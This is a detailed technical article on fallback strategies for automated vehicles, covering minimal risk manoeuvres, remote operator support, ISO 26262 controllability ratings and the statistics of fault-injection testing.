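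Stopping in the left lane is hardly better. A driver who comes round a bend at 130 km/h and sees the stationary car 100 metres ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² hits it at 86 km/h. If the car's forward view is intact, it can slow down gradually with its hazard lights on, which gives other drivers more time to react. Nearby automated vehicles could also make room for it. Kröger and Brettin describe a proposal for such "concerted" MRMs, but according to the *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System*, they depend heavily on communication between vehicles and on precise positioning.

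The manufacturer can avoid much of this danger before any fault occurs by duplicating the sensors that cover the adjacent lanes, or by keeping the car in the right lane, where it can reach a better stopping place without crossing another lane. Keeping to the right lane is cheaper, but the car will often be slowed by lorries.

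## Remote staff and what happens after the stop

A stopped driverless car is an obstacle until it drives on or someone removes it. Operators employ remote staff to shorten that time, and the same staff respond to requests for help from cars that are still on their way. They can't replace the on-board fallback, because their help arrives too late in an emergency and depends on a radio link that may fail.

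### Assistance, driving and recovery

In remote assistance, a distant person gives the car information or advice, but the ADS still does the driving. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators about their use of remote assistance. The published replies from Aurora (2026) and six other companies include examples. When a Motional robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a proposed plan to the company's centre. An agent there can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The ADS carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.

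In remote driving, a person away from the vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes in real time, often with a steering wheel and pedals. The vehicle doesn't need an ADS for this.

The operator can also send someone to the car. This is the only help that still works when the car has no power, no link or no steering, but it can take a long time to arrive. In San Francisco, police and firefighters have often moved the cars themselves. City officials and Waymo agree that moving the cars depends too much on first responders, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

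### Delay and loss of the link

If video reaches a remote driver 0.3 seconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is already about 4 metres beyond the position the driver sees. The command to brake then takes more time to reach the car.

In the earlier van example, the car had to start braking within 1.1 seconds of the fault. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. Even if a remote driver were watching the car when the fault occurred, a round trip with a delay of 0.25 seconds each way would leave 0.6 seconds to recognise the danger and brake. Remote assistance takes longer. Waymo's reply to the senator gives the average time between a request and the answer as "a matter of seconds", and the car covers 69 metres in five seconds.

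A short delay matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice than when someone is driving it remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the operators' replies, cites research suggesting that a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no comparable limit for remote assistance in research or federal standards. The report criticises Waymo for the longer delay in communicating with its overseas staff, but an extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds a person needs to assess the scene.

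The link can also fail completely. It depends on mobile phone masts and on how many other people are using the network, and the manufacturer controls neither. A second network provider helps, but Brettin and colleagues stress that it can't guarantee a connection.

Some faults disable the car and cut off remote help at the same time. A power failure, for example, may shut down both the driving computer and the modem. Remote staff also see the road mainly through the car's sensors, so mud on the cameras blocks their view too.

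A level 4 car must therefore be able to stop safely without an answer from remote staff. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars start an MRM if the link fails during a support session, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

### Limiting remote driving to places where the car can stop alone

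Remote driving seems most useful outside the ODD, where the ADS can't cope. But if the link fails there, the ADS may be unable to stop the car safely, as in the earlier roadworks example. Brettin and colleagues point out that there is little reason to call a remote driver inside the ODD.

A May 2026 proposal gives remote operation its own operational design domain. A person may drive or guide the car remotely only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote link. The automated driving system may provide that manoeuvre, or the manufacturer may add a separate system solely to stop the car safely.

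In one example, the ADS can drive on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather but not in rain. A remote driver may take over in rain, because the vehicle can still perform an MRM on its own. Neither may drive in snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

Stopping the car is easier for an automated system than driving it through the roadworks. Low speed also helps, because the system needs a much shorter detection range for workers and barriers.

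Under this rule, the manufacturer no longer has to prove that the link is reliable enough to prevent accidents, a proof that Brettin and colleagues consider almost impossible. A bad connection would interrupt more trips, but each interruption should end in a controlled stop.

The rule also means that operators can't use remote drivers everywhere the ADS can't continue driving. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a stopping system with no human backup is itself a level 4 system, so the manufacturer still has to do the most difficult part of the work. The car or the remote driver must also recognise the edge of this additional ODD, and may fail to. The proposal is still a concept, illustrated with examples rather than tests.

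### Leaving a minimal-risk condition

Standards and regulations describe the MRM in some detail but say little about what should happen once the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin examined this in August 2026 for privately owned automated cars. They listed nearly 30 causes of an MRM in three groups:

- Problems within the ODD, including accidents, hardware and software faults, power failure, a lost radio link, and sudden changes such as flash ice.
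- Reaching the limits of the ODD, for example when the sensors no longer provide reliable information.
- Events the designers did not expect or consider, including incorrect behaviour by passengers.

The cause of the stop matters because some problems clear up by themselves. A car that stopped because of heavy rain may be able to continue as soon as the rain ends, but a failed power supply needs repair.

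A remote operator can leave the car where it is, return it to normal traffic, or let it "limp" slowly to a better place. The table summarises the options Kröger and Brettin discuss.

| Where the car has stopped | After a fault | After reaching an ODD limit or an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Find out whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue |
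| Motorway shoulder | Stay, limp to an exit, or rejoin traffic if the fault allows | Stay or limp to an exit; rejoin traffic only if the cause has gone and merging is safe enough |
| Lane on another road | Move aside, unless the fault makes moving more dangerous | Move aside slowly, unless driving outside the ODD is too risky |
| Shoulder of another road | Stay and arrange recovery | Stay, or continue once the cause has gone |

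When a car has stopped in a motorway lane, moving it is usually the safest option, but it can also increase the risk. The link may fail halfway through the manoeuvre, or a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers may have adjusted to the stationary car and not expect it to move.

In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, a car stopped for half an hour had a 3 per cent chance of being hit in the lane and a 0.03 per cent chance on the shoulder. If recovery takes that long, moving to the shoulder lowers the overall risk even if the move has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a collision. Once the car is on the shoulder, driving back into traffic would reduce the risk further only if the chance of a collision were below 0.03 per cent.

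Rejoining fast traffic is also harder. A car that pulls out from a standstill and accelerates at 2 m/s² loses 48 metres to a vehicle travelling at a steady 50 km/h before it matches that speed. On a motorway with traffic at 100 km/h, it loses 193 metres. The car can reduce the gap it needs by accelerating along the shoulder first, if the shoulder is long and clear enough. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may reasonably leave a car on a motorway shoulder even when its ADS is ready to continue.

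They explored five of the causes in more detail with "scenario trees", which start from a cause and branch at yes-or-no questions, such as whether a backup power supply works. Up to eight specialists drew up the trees in two brainstorming sessions. The branches have no probabilities, and the risk levels in the accompanying diagrams are only illustrative, so the method can't establish which option is safest. It can, however, reveal decisions that a manufacturer has overlooked.

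Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. This leaves the operator with a difficult judgement, which they may have to make suddenly after a long quiet period and with incomplete data. In some cases both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding places from the ODD if an MRM there would leave the car in that situation, even if the ADS can normally drive there.

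### When many cars ask at once

Remote staff can support many cars as long as the cars need help at different times. If 20 people each clear a request in 30 seconds, they can handle 40 requests a minute. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each send one request an hour produces only about 17 a minute. But if 200 cars send requests at the same moment, each person has ten to clear, and the last cars wait five minutes.

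A lasting disturbance is worse than a single burst. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each car now needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The 1,000 cars start by sending 100 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40. The queue grows until about 600 cars are waiting. The 400 still driving then send about 40 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. Each car waits about 15 minutes for every ten minutes it drives.

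Remote support suffers a common-cause failure when one event makes many cars ask for help at once, even though each car may be working as designed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in requests during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 created a backlog and delayed the answers. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo explains that its cars sometimes ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights and wait until someone answers. Hundreds of cars waiting at once can block a city's junctions, even though waiting is a cautious choice for each car.

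The blocked cars can then obstruct one another. Walker Smith notes in a Stanford Center for Internet and Society post that staff may have to free particular robotaxis before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. The overload can also delay people trying to report the problem. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders that evening.

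Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the two are hard to separate, because the software determines how often cars send requests to remote staff and whether they block a lane while waiting.

According to Zoox's reply to the senator, the company monitors how busy its staff are, and can bring in more people, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Waymo also reassigns work if one of its centres fails. A second centre protects well against a fire at the first, but adds little in a surge if its staff are already busy with the same fleet. Cars that needed fewer confirmations, or could leave the traffic lane before requesting one, would help more.

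### What operators disclosed in 2026

The replies to Markey and the follow-up correspondence contain the most detailed public comparison of remote operations. The delays below are one-way.

| Company | Location of staff | Delay | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Advise |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 0.10–0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s | Suggest or approve driving choices |
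| Motional | Nevada | 0.3 s from the car, 0.08 s to it | Approve plans or suggest paths |
| Nuro | United States | 0.2 s | Give limited, structured advice |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Advise, and drive remotely at up to 16 km/h |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s abroad | Advise, and in rare cases prompt a stopped car to move at 3 km/h |
| Zoox | Several US centres | At worst 0.33 s | Advise and suggest paths |

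Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. The ratio doesn't show how quickly the agents could clear a surge in requests, because each agent is allowed to handle only the types of request they are certified for. A US-based team deals with collisions and other complex events.

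Remote staff only advise, except at Tesla, where they may take direct control of a stationary car as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. At 16 km/h, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, which makes remote driving more manageable than at normal road speeds.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to a motorway shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The tool addresses the case in which Kröger and Brettin see the strongest reason to move, but the car travels at 3 km/h, so covering 10 metres takes about 11 seconds.

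All the companies told the senator that their ADS would not follow dangerous advice. This protection works best when the car can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist entering the suggested path. But a car that requests help because it can't interpret the scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

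### Remote help and weak self-monitoring

Critics say remote staff may hide how poorly a car can judge and handle situations on its own. If staff often resolve the car's uncertainties, its record reflects their judgement as well as its own. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help.

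The operators reply that the ADS performs the whole driving task and treats remote advice as supplementary. Waymo says its cars may request advice even when they can proceed confidently, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. It also says that requests per mile have fallen substantially, and considers their raw number immaterial to the ADS's performance. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. That suggests progress with such obstacles, but a smaller share doesn't show that the total number of interactions fell.

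The number of requests for help alone would be a poor measure of self-monitoring. A car has to detect its own uncertainty before it can request help, so a request is partly evidence that the monitoring works. A car that rarely requests help may be very capable, or it may fail to detect its mistakes. To tell which, regulators would also need to know how often the car should have requested help and didn't. They would also benefit from knowing how often a car that requested help could not proceed on its own, since those cases show the limits of its driving better than requests it resolved alone.

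Waymo's agents don't continuously watch the cars, so if a car fails to detect a problem, it sends no request and nobody intervenes. Kröger and Brettin's scenario trees included cases in which a car would have kept driving while violating traffic rules or its design limits, which led them to ask whether continuous outside monitoring is necessary. Such monitoring could catch some of these errors, but a company that depended on it would be relying on people for the observability that a level 4 car is supposed to have on board.

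## Measuring controllability without a driver

Manufacturers already rate controllability for every dangerous malfunction of a car's electronics, but the ISO 26262 rating measures what people, above all the driver, can do about the malfunction. In a driverless car, most faults therefore get the worst rating, whether the car has an excellent fallback or none. Rating the fallback itself would distinguish these cars, but a good rating takes hundreds or thousands of tests for each kind of fault.

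### From three ratings to an integrity level

The rating belongs to the concept phase of development, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers. Engineers list how a system could malfunction, combine each malfunction with the situations in which it could happen, and rate every combination on three scales. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives their end points:

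| Scale | What engineers estimate | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0, no injuries | S3, fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in that situation | E0, almost never | E4, very frequently |
| Driver controllability | How well an average driver could avoid the harm | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

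As a guide, C1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90 per cent, and C3 fewer than 90 per cent. Engineers often have to estimate these shares. In the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), Helen Monkhouse, a safety engineer, recalls many lively debates with colleagues about them.

The sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strictly the manufacturer has to develop and test the parts involved.

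| Sum | Level | Target for dangerous random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | At most once in 100 million hours |
| 9 | ASIL C | At most once in 10 million hours |
| 8 | ASIL B | At most once in 10 million hours |
| 7 | ASIL A | None |
| 6 or less | QM | None |

QM stands for "quality management" and means that ordinary engineering practice is enough. A zero on any scale also leads to QM.

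A case from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, shows how much an ASIL can depend on driver controllability. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction while someone crosses the lane 33 metres ahead. Human experts chose S3, E4 and C1, which add up to 8, or ASIL B. A language model chose C3 instead, which gives ASIL D. The experts' choice of C1 is reasonable, since a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at only 4 m/s² stops in 32 metres.

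### C3 by default

For vehicles at level 3 and above, Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise generally to C3, because the person on board may be unable to drive. The change affects even parts unrelated to automation. A brake booster, for example, amplifies the force of the driver's foot, and if it fails, most drivers can still stop by pressing harder. With invented ratings of S3, E4 and C1, the booster needs ASIL B. In a driverless car nobody can press harder, so C1 becomes C3, the same booster needs ASIL D, and its permitted rate of dangerous hardware failures falls to a tenth.

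Shah and Ibarra (2025) report in *Controllability and Driving Automation* that this raises suppliers' development costs and lets manufacturers reuse fewer existing parts, although the parts work and fail exactly as before. An analyst has to either assume the worst case or rate the risk in some other way and no longer conform to the standard. Shah and Ibarra therefore want a new definition of controllability that also covers vehicles without human intervention. They consider this difficult because the definition has to suit both kinds of vehicle and preserve the principles of the old one so that it introduces no new risks.

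The case for a new definition is convincing for faults that an ADS can handle at least as well as a driver. An ADS that switches to a second brake unit within a tenth of a second may cope with a failed booster better than most people would. But even under a new definition, the manufacturer would still have to show that the ADS can do this.

Counting on a driver can also make a rating too lenient, because a driver who is legally responsible for the vehicle may still not react in time. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) analyses a level 2 feature that steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Unintended activation received only a QM rating, with no safe state required, because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. A separate analysis under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, still found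 a potentially unsafe scenario.

ISO is redrafting Parts 1 and 3 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. Part 1, which contains the vocabulary, was a working draft in March 2026. Omnex (2026), a training company, expects the standard's third edition in the second quarter of 2028.

### Driver assumptions in existing parts

Many driverless vehicles are conventional models with an ADS added, so their brakes, steering and lights were rated in an analysis that assumed a driver. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in the post *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn against relying on these ratings once the driver is gone. The ADS must then do whatever the original analysis expected the driver to do about a fault. The post is an excerpt from their conference paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019).

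A driver may have to press hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, control the car after a tyre bursts, pump the brakes when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery road, or stop by starlight after the headlights fail. A company that adds an ADS to another manufacturer's vehicle may never see the original analysis, and would then have to guess which of these tasks its software must perform.

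Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining or reconstructing the assumptions, then showing that the ADS can do what the driver was supposed to do. If the assumptions are unavailable, engineers should analyse how each component could fail and whether the ADS would react safely. They should also treat defects reported in comparable production cars as faults that can happen again. One such defect is a drivetrain that signals the wrong direction of travel. A driver would probably notice the car rolling backwards, but an ADS that relied on this signal might not.

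Guidance for newer technology also assumes a driver. In steer-by-wire, electronic signals replace the mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the front wheels. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* sets requirements for manual driving with the driver's hands on the wheel but none for automated steering. A manufacturer that used such a system in a driverless car would need further analysis.

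To find hidden assumptions, engineers need a systematic description of what drivers do. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) divides driving into strategy (such as choosing a route), manoeuvring (such as negotiating a junction) and control (such as steering). The driver or machine maintains an internal picture of the surroundings and compares it with new observations. A mismatch can prompt a correction at any of the three levels. For each task, an analyst notes who performs it, who monitors it and who could recognise and avert danger.

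Monkhouse and colleagues tried the model on three features at levels 1 to 3. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, still has to watch for cars cutting in, because people recognise this manoeuvre earlier than the system does. They also found tasks missing from the standard list they used, such as monitoring the automation.

At level 4, the machine would have to take over every entry in the human column, and any task it performs without monitoring would be a gap in observability. Monkhouse and colleagues did not test the model at that level. The model doesn't represent time or produce a rating, so engineers can use it to help find what a fallback must do but not to measure how well the fallback does it. Monkhouse (2022) continued the work in a doctoral thesis on control shared between people and machines.

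### Rating the people around the vehicle

Even without a driver, the rating need not always be C3, because other road users can also avert harm. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) took this approach in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, which covers a vehicle that follows road workers along a motorway's hard shoulder. During unmanned operation, controllability depended on passing drivers.

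Stolte and colleagues also rated the drive to the site, when a person drives the vehicle at up to 90 km/h and a fault could make it brake suddenly. They assumed that a driver 35 metres behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid hitting it, and they rated this case C2. If the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, say at 7 m/s², the driver behind needs 45 metres and will hit it, because the gap is only 35. They rated this case C3, which raised the level from ASIL B to ASIL C.

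During unmanned operation, the worst hazard was steering into traffic. The team first assigned ASIL D to keeping the vehicle on the hard shoulder, which placed strict demands on its perception, control software and actuators. They then considered limiting the steering angle, which Nolte and colleagues put at 3 degrees. Without the limit, a vehicle at full steering lock would swing across the motorway too quickly for others to react, so the hazard was rated S3, E4 and C3. With the limit, the vehicle would drift into the next lane at perhaps 0.4 metres per second, and the driver of an approaching car could easily avoid it. This lowered the controllability rating from C3 to C1. Only the limiter then needed ASIL D, and the requirement for keeping to the shoulder fell to ASIL B.

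This design method is useful because a simple limiter is much easier than perception software to develop to the strictest level. It works here because the vehicle travels at no more than 12 km/h and motorway curves are gentle. A robotaxi has to turn at junctions, so it could use such a limit only at higher speeds.

Obstacle detection received only a QM rating, partly because a person standing in front of such a slow vehicle can step aside, which nobody could count on at 50 km/h. The severity and driver controllability ratings also came purely from expert judgement, and Stolte and colleagues warn that experts may miss scenarios.

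### Transferability

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the vehicle's own fallback. It divides driver controllability into Transferability, which concerns the vehicle, and Predictability, which concerns the people around it. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

Transferability is the vehicle's ability to pass control from its main driving function to a fallback and reach an MRC or another safe state within the FTTI, without creating new hazards. Each claim covers one kind of fault in one "slice" of the ODD, such as dry city streets in daylight. An evidence record has to accompany the claim. For the earlier van example, it could look like this:

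| Entry | Van example |
|---|---|
| ODD slice | Dry city street, daylight, 50 km/h |
| Kind of fault | Loss of forward sensing |
| Scene | Van across the lane, 40 m ahead |
| Type of MRM | Stop in the lane |
| FTTI | 2.9 s |
| Detection delay | 0.2 s |
| Delay until the fallback starts | 0.5 s |
| Time to MRC | 4.0 s |
| Stopping place | In the lane, 9 m short of the van |
| Probability of success | Unknown after one run |
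| Confidence interval | Unknown after one run |

The example shows a problem with the definition, which counts the car as failing because it stops 1.1 seconds after the FTTI runs out, even though it avoids the van. Shinde and colleagues give two sets of class criteria, and one suits this case better because it compares only the start of the fallback with the deadline.

The classes run from T0 to T3, and a lower number is better, as with C0 to C3.

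| Class | Quality of the fallback | Typical stopping place |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Fully redundant, consistently in time | The intended minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Reliable with reduced functions, usually in time | Shoulder or another safe place |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain, fails in identifiable conditions | In the lane, under control |
| T3 | Undefined, or often impossible in time | Unsuitable or undefined |

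The controllability class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate. For example, 20 successes in 20 trials show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 86 per cent.

A fallback may also work less well on the road than its design suggests. Shinde and colleagues express the difference as

ΔT = T_achievable − T_designed,

where T_designed is the class that the vehicle's redundancy should provide and T_achievable is the class that tests support in a particular scene. Suppose a car is designed to reach the shoulder and claims T1. In a tunnel without a shoulder, it may achieve only T2, a gap of 1. The manufacturer then has to qualify the claim, test further or remove such tunnels from the ODD. If glare at the tunnel exit also prevents a controlled stop in the lane, the car achieves T3, and the gap of 2 makes the claim invalid there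 unless the design or the ODD changes.

Shinde and colleagues consider a positive gap normal at the start of testing, as long as the manufacturer records it. The comparison is useful because a list of duplicate parts can't show whether the car has anywhere to stop.

### Predictability

Other road users are more likely to avoid a collision if they can anticipate what the car will do. Predictability describes how well they can do this from its movement, its signals and the scene, before they have to commit to a response. Shinde and colleagues measure it through four channels:

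- Contextual conformity compares the car's movement with a model of the movements people would expect. The score is the share of expected movements that are at least as unlikely as the car's own, so a score of 0.02 means very unusual driving.
- Intent clarity measures how certain an observer can be about the car's next manoeuvre.
- Signal consistency covers how early the car indicates and how often its signals contradict its movement.
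- Kinematic surprise counts abrupt changes in acceleration that have no explanation.

The formula for intent clarity is

S = 1 − H / log N,

where N is the number of possible intentions and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the observer's beliefs about them. If a pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to stop or drive on, S is 0. If the pedestrian is 90 per cent sure that it will stop, S is 0.53, and complete certainty gives 1. The right intention also has to become clear early enough. A pedestrian who must decide within 4 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to respond has to recognise it within 2.5 seconds.

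Each channel gets a class from P0 to P3, and the worst of these becomes the overall class. P0 means all four channels stay within their limits, and P1 allows isolated, explained exceptions. At P2, at least one channel fails in identifiable conditions or for particular observers, such as cyclists. At P3, a channel fails systematically or several fail at once.

Fallbacks are a difficult case for kinematic surprise. Hard braking doesn't count as surprising if it has an observable or validated explanation, such as a pedestrian whom others can't see. If a sensor failure inside the car also counted as an explanation, the channel would record nothing unusual, even though the braking would still surprise the driver behind.

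The model of expected movements is another weakness because it may come from recordings of human driving, which can include unsafe habits, as Shinde and colleagues acknowledge. A low conformity score therefore needs an explanation but doesn't prove that the car drove dangerously.

### The combined class

Shinde and colleagues combine the two classes with the formula

C_u = min(3, T + penalty).

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. This gives the following classes:

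| | P0 or P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| T1 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| T2 | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| T3 | C3 | C3 | C3 |

Suppose a robotaxi reliably pulls over after its forward lidar fails, so it is rated T1. On unlit streets, however, it indicates too late for cyclists to anticipate the manoeuvre. Signal consistency fails in those conditions, so Predictability is P2. The combined class is min(3, 1 + 1) = 2, or C2.

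With S3 and E4, a combined class of C2 would bring the sum to 9 and lower the level from ASIL D to ASIL C. Shinde and colleagues do not allow this, because they treat the combined class as supplementary evidence. If the official rating is C3, the level stays at ASIL D. This is easy to misread, because the proposal also puts the combined class in the controllability column of the hazard analysis, where it is meant to inform the official rating. The restriction is cautious, but it leaves Shah and Ibarra's problem unsolved, since unchanged parts still have to meet the stricter level.

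The formula is one of several conventions that Shinde and colleagues consider. Another takes the worse of the two classes, which also gives C2 for the robotaxi. This rule is stricter than the formula for T0 with P3, giving C3 instead of C2, but more lenient for T2 with P2, giving C2 instead of C3. Shinde and colleagues leave to future work a comparison of the rules against data on hazardous events.

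The lack of calibrated thresholds is a more serious objection. The criteria for T0 to T3 use words such as "consistently" and "usually", so each manufacturer would have to set figures for its own vehicles and conditions. One might award T1 for a success rate of 95 per cent while another required 99.9 per cent. Until the industry agrees on figures, the evidence records are more useful than the classes for comparing vehicles, because they contain the success rates and the assumptions behind them.

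### How many trials a fallback needs

Engineers can estimate a fallback's success rate through fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and recording the response. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To support a success rate of at least p with 95 per cent confidence, n has to be large enough that

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p.

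For p = 0.99, n is 299. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of trials if exactly one fails.

| Success rate to support | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 | 47,000 |

Three hundred trials without a failure support a success rate of only 99 per cent, and supporting 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000. A fallback that works 99.9 per cent of the time has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials, so even a good one may not pass at the first attempt. If engineers then change the software, they have to start counting again because, as Schildbach notes, the system must strictly speaking stay the same throughout such tests.

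The success rate a car needs depends on how often it uses the fallback. If it uses the fallback once in 10,000 hours, a 99 per cent success rate means one failed fallback in a million hours. Reducing this to one in 100 million hours, the figure that ASIL D sets for hardware failures, requires a success rate of 99.99 per cent, which takes about 30,000 trials to demonstrate.

These numbers apply to each kind of fault in each ODD slice. With 20 kinds of fault and 50 slices, there are 1,000 combinations, and supporting a 99.9 per cent success rate in every combination takes 3 million trials. At ten minutes each on a test track, the trials would take 57 years of continuous testing. Broader slices reduce the number of trials but can hide weaknesses. If engineers spread 300 successful trials evenly over 30 sets of conditions, each set gets only ten, which support a success rate of just 74 per cent.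 Engineers should also define the slices before testing, so that they can't draw the boundaries around the failures afterwards.

Simulation makes millions of trials practical, but running an identical simulation 3,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once. The runs have to vary in ways that matter on the road, and they can't reveal a problem that the simulator leaves out. For the higher classes, Shinde and colleagues call for accelerated testing, evidence that the scenarios cover the slice, and statistical methods for rare events. In one such method, engineers test dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weight the results by their real frequency. This reduces the number of trials needed only if engineers know which situations are dangerous and roughly how common they are.

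### Other measures of a fallback

Manufacturers can also measure individual parts of a fallback, which takes fewer tests but leaves more out. (Gramians measure the effort a manoeuvre takes and ability monitors estimate what a car can do at the moment, but neither counts how often fallbacks succeed.)

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic coverage | Share of a part's dangerous hardware failures that its checks detect | Perception errors by working hardware |
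| Detection delay | Time from the fault to the alarm | Whether the car can still respond |
| Time to MRC | Time from the fault to the stable stop | Danger during and after the stop |
| Safety performance indicator | Whether a measured value still supports a safety claim | Problems that no claim covers |

Diagnostic coverage is useful for computers and other electronics. If a computer has 1,000 dangerous failures in a billion hours and its checks detect 99 per cent of them, ten remain undetected, which just meets the ASIL D target. This assumes that the car responds correctly to the 990 detected failures.

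The average detection delay can be short even when some delays are dangerously long. Suppose a monitor takes 0.2 seconds in 95 of 100 trials and 2 seconds in the other five. In the van example, the car must brake within 1.1 seconds, and decision and transfer take 0.3, which leaves 0.8 for detection. The average delay of 0.29 seconds meets that deadline, but the car would still hit the van in the five slow trials. Manufacturers therefore need to report how often the delay exceeds the deadline.

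A short time to MRC isn't always good either, because harder braking increases the risk of being hit from behind. Stopping on a shoulder may also be safer than stopping sooner in the lane, so the time means little unless we also know where the vehicle stopped.

Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires manufacturers to make an evidence-based argument that their product is safe. An indicator compares a measurement with a threshold for a particular claim in that argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. Some indicators give early warning, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, while others count harmful events, such as collisions. A performance goal such as smooth cornering counts as a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

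Suppose a manufacturer claims that at most 1 in 1,000 MRMs takes longer than ten seconds. If 3 of the first 500 do, the claim is probably wrong, because the chance of three or more at the claimed rate is only 1.4 per cent. The manufacturer can use this indicator to keep testing the claim in service, where the fleet meets conditions that the engineers never thought to include in fault-injection tests. But a car that fails to detect a fault starts no MRM, so this indicator would miss the most dangerous cases. The manufacturer would need a separate indicator for undetected faults.

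### Counting the same fallback twice

A manufacturer can lower the required integrity level by counting a backup as controllability before determining that level. It can instead count the backup afterwards, as a safety measure that helps to meet the level. ISO 26262 allows the second option through "decomposition", in which two sufficiently independent parts share a requirement and each can have a lower level.

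A hazard rated S3, E4 and C3 requires ASIL D, which two independent channels can meet at ASIL B each. If the manufacturer first uses the backup channel to justify a C1 rating, the level falls to ASIL B, and decomposition then allows two channels at ASIL A. The hardware is the same, but counting the backup twice has lowered the requirements for both channels.

Shinde and colleagues prohibit counting a fallback towards Transferability in the hazard analysis and then again as a safety measure, unless its availability is part of the system's definition and the manufacturer justifies it for the hazard in question.

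A similar error occurs in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026), which examines driverless delivery vans that follow instructions from sensors and computers in a depot. For fast driving among pedestrians, the paper assigns ASIL C to the depot's sensing but only ASIL B to the vans' own obstacle detection and brakes. It justifies the lower level on the grounds that the vans' automatic emergency braking provides some controllability without the depot's help. But the emergency braking relies on the same obstacle detection and brakes, so if either fails, the van loses the protection that justified the lower level.

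The vans also stop if they lose contact with the depot for more than 3 seconds. Pandey and colleagues chose this limit because their sensors have a range of 10 metres, which they say a van covers in 3 seconds at 15 miles per hour. At that speed, a van covers 20 metres in 3 seconds. A fault-injection test that recorded the distance as well as the delay would have exposed the mistake.

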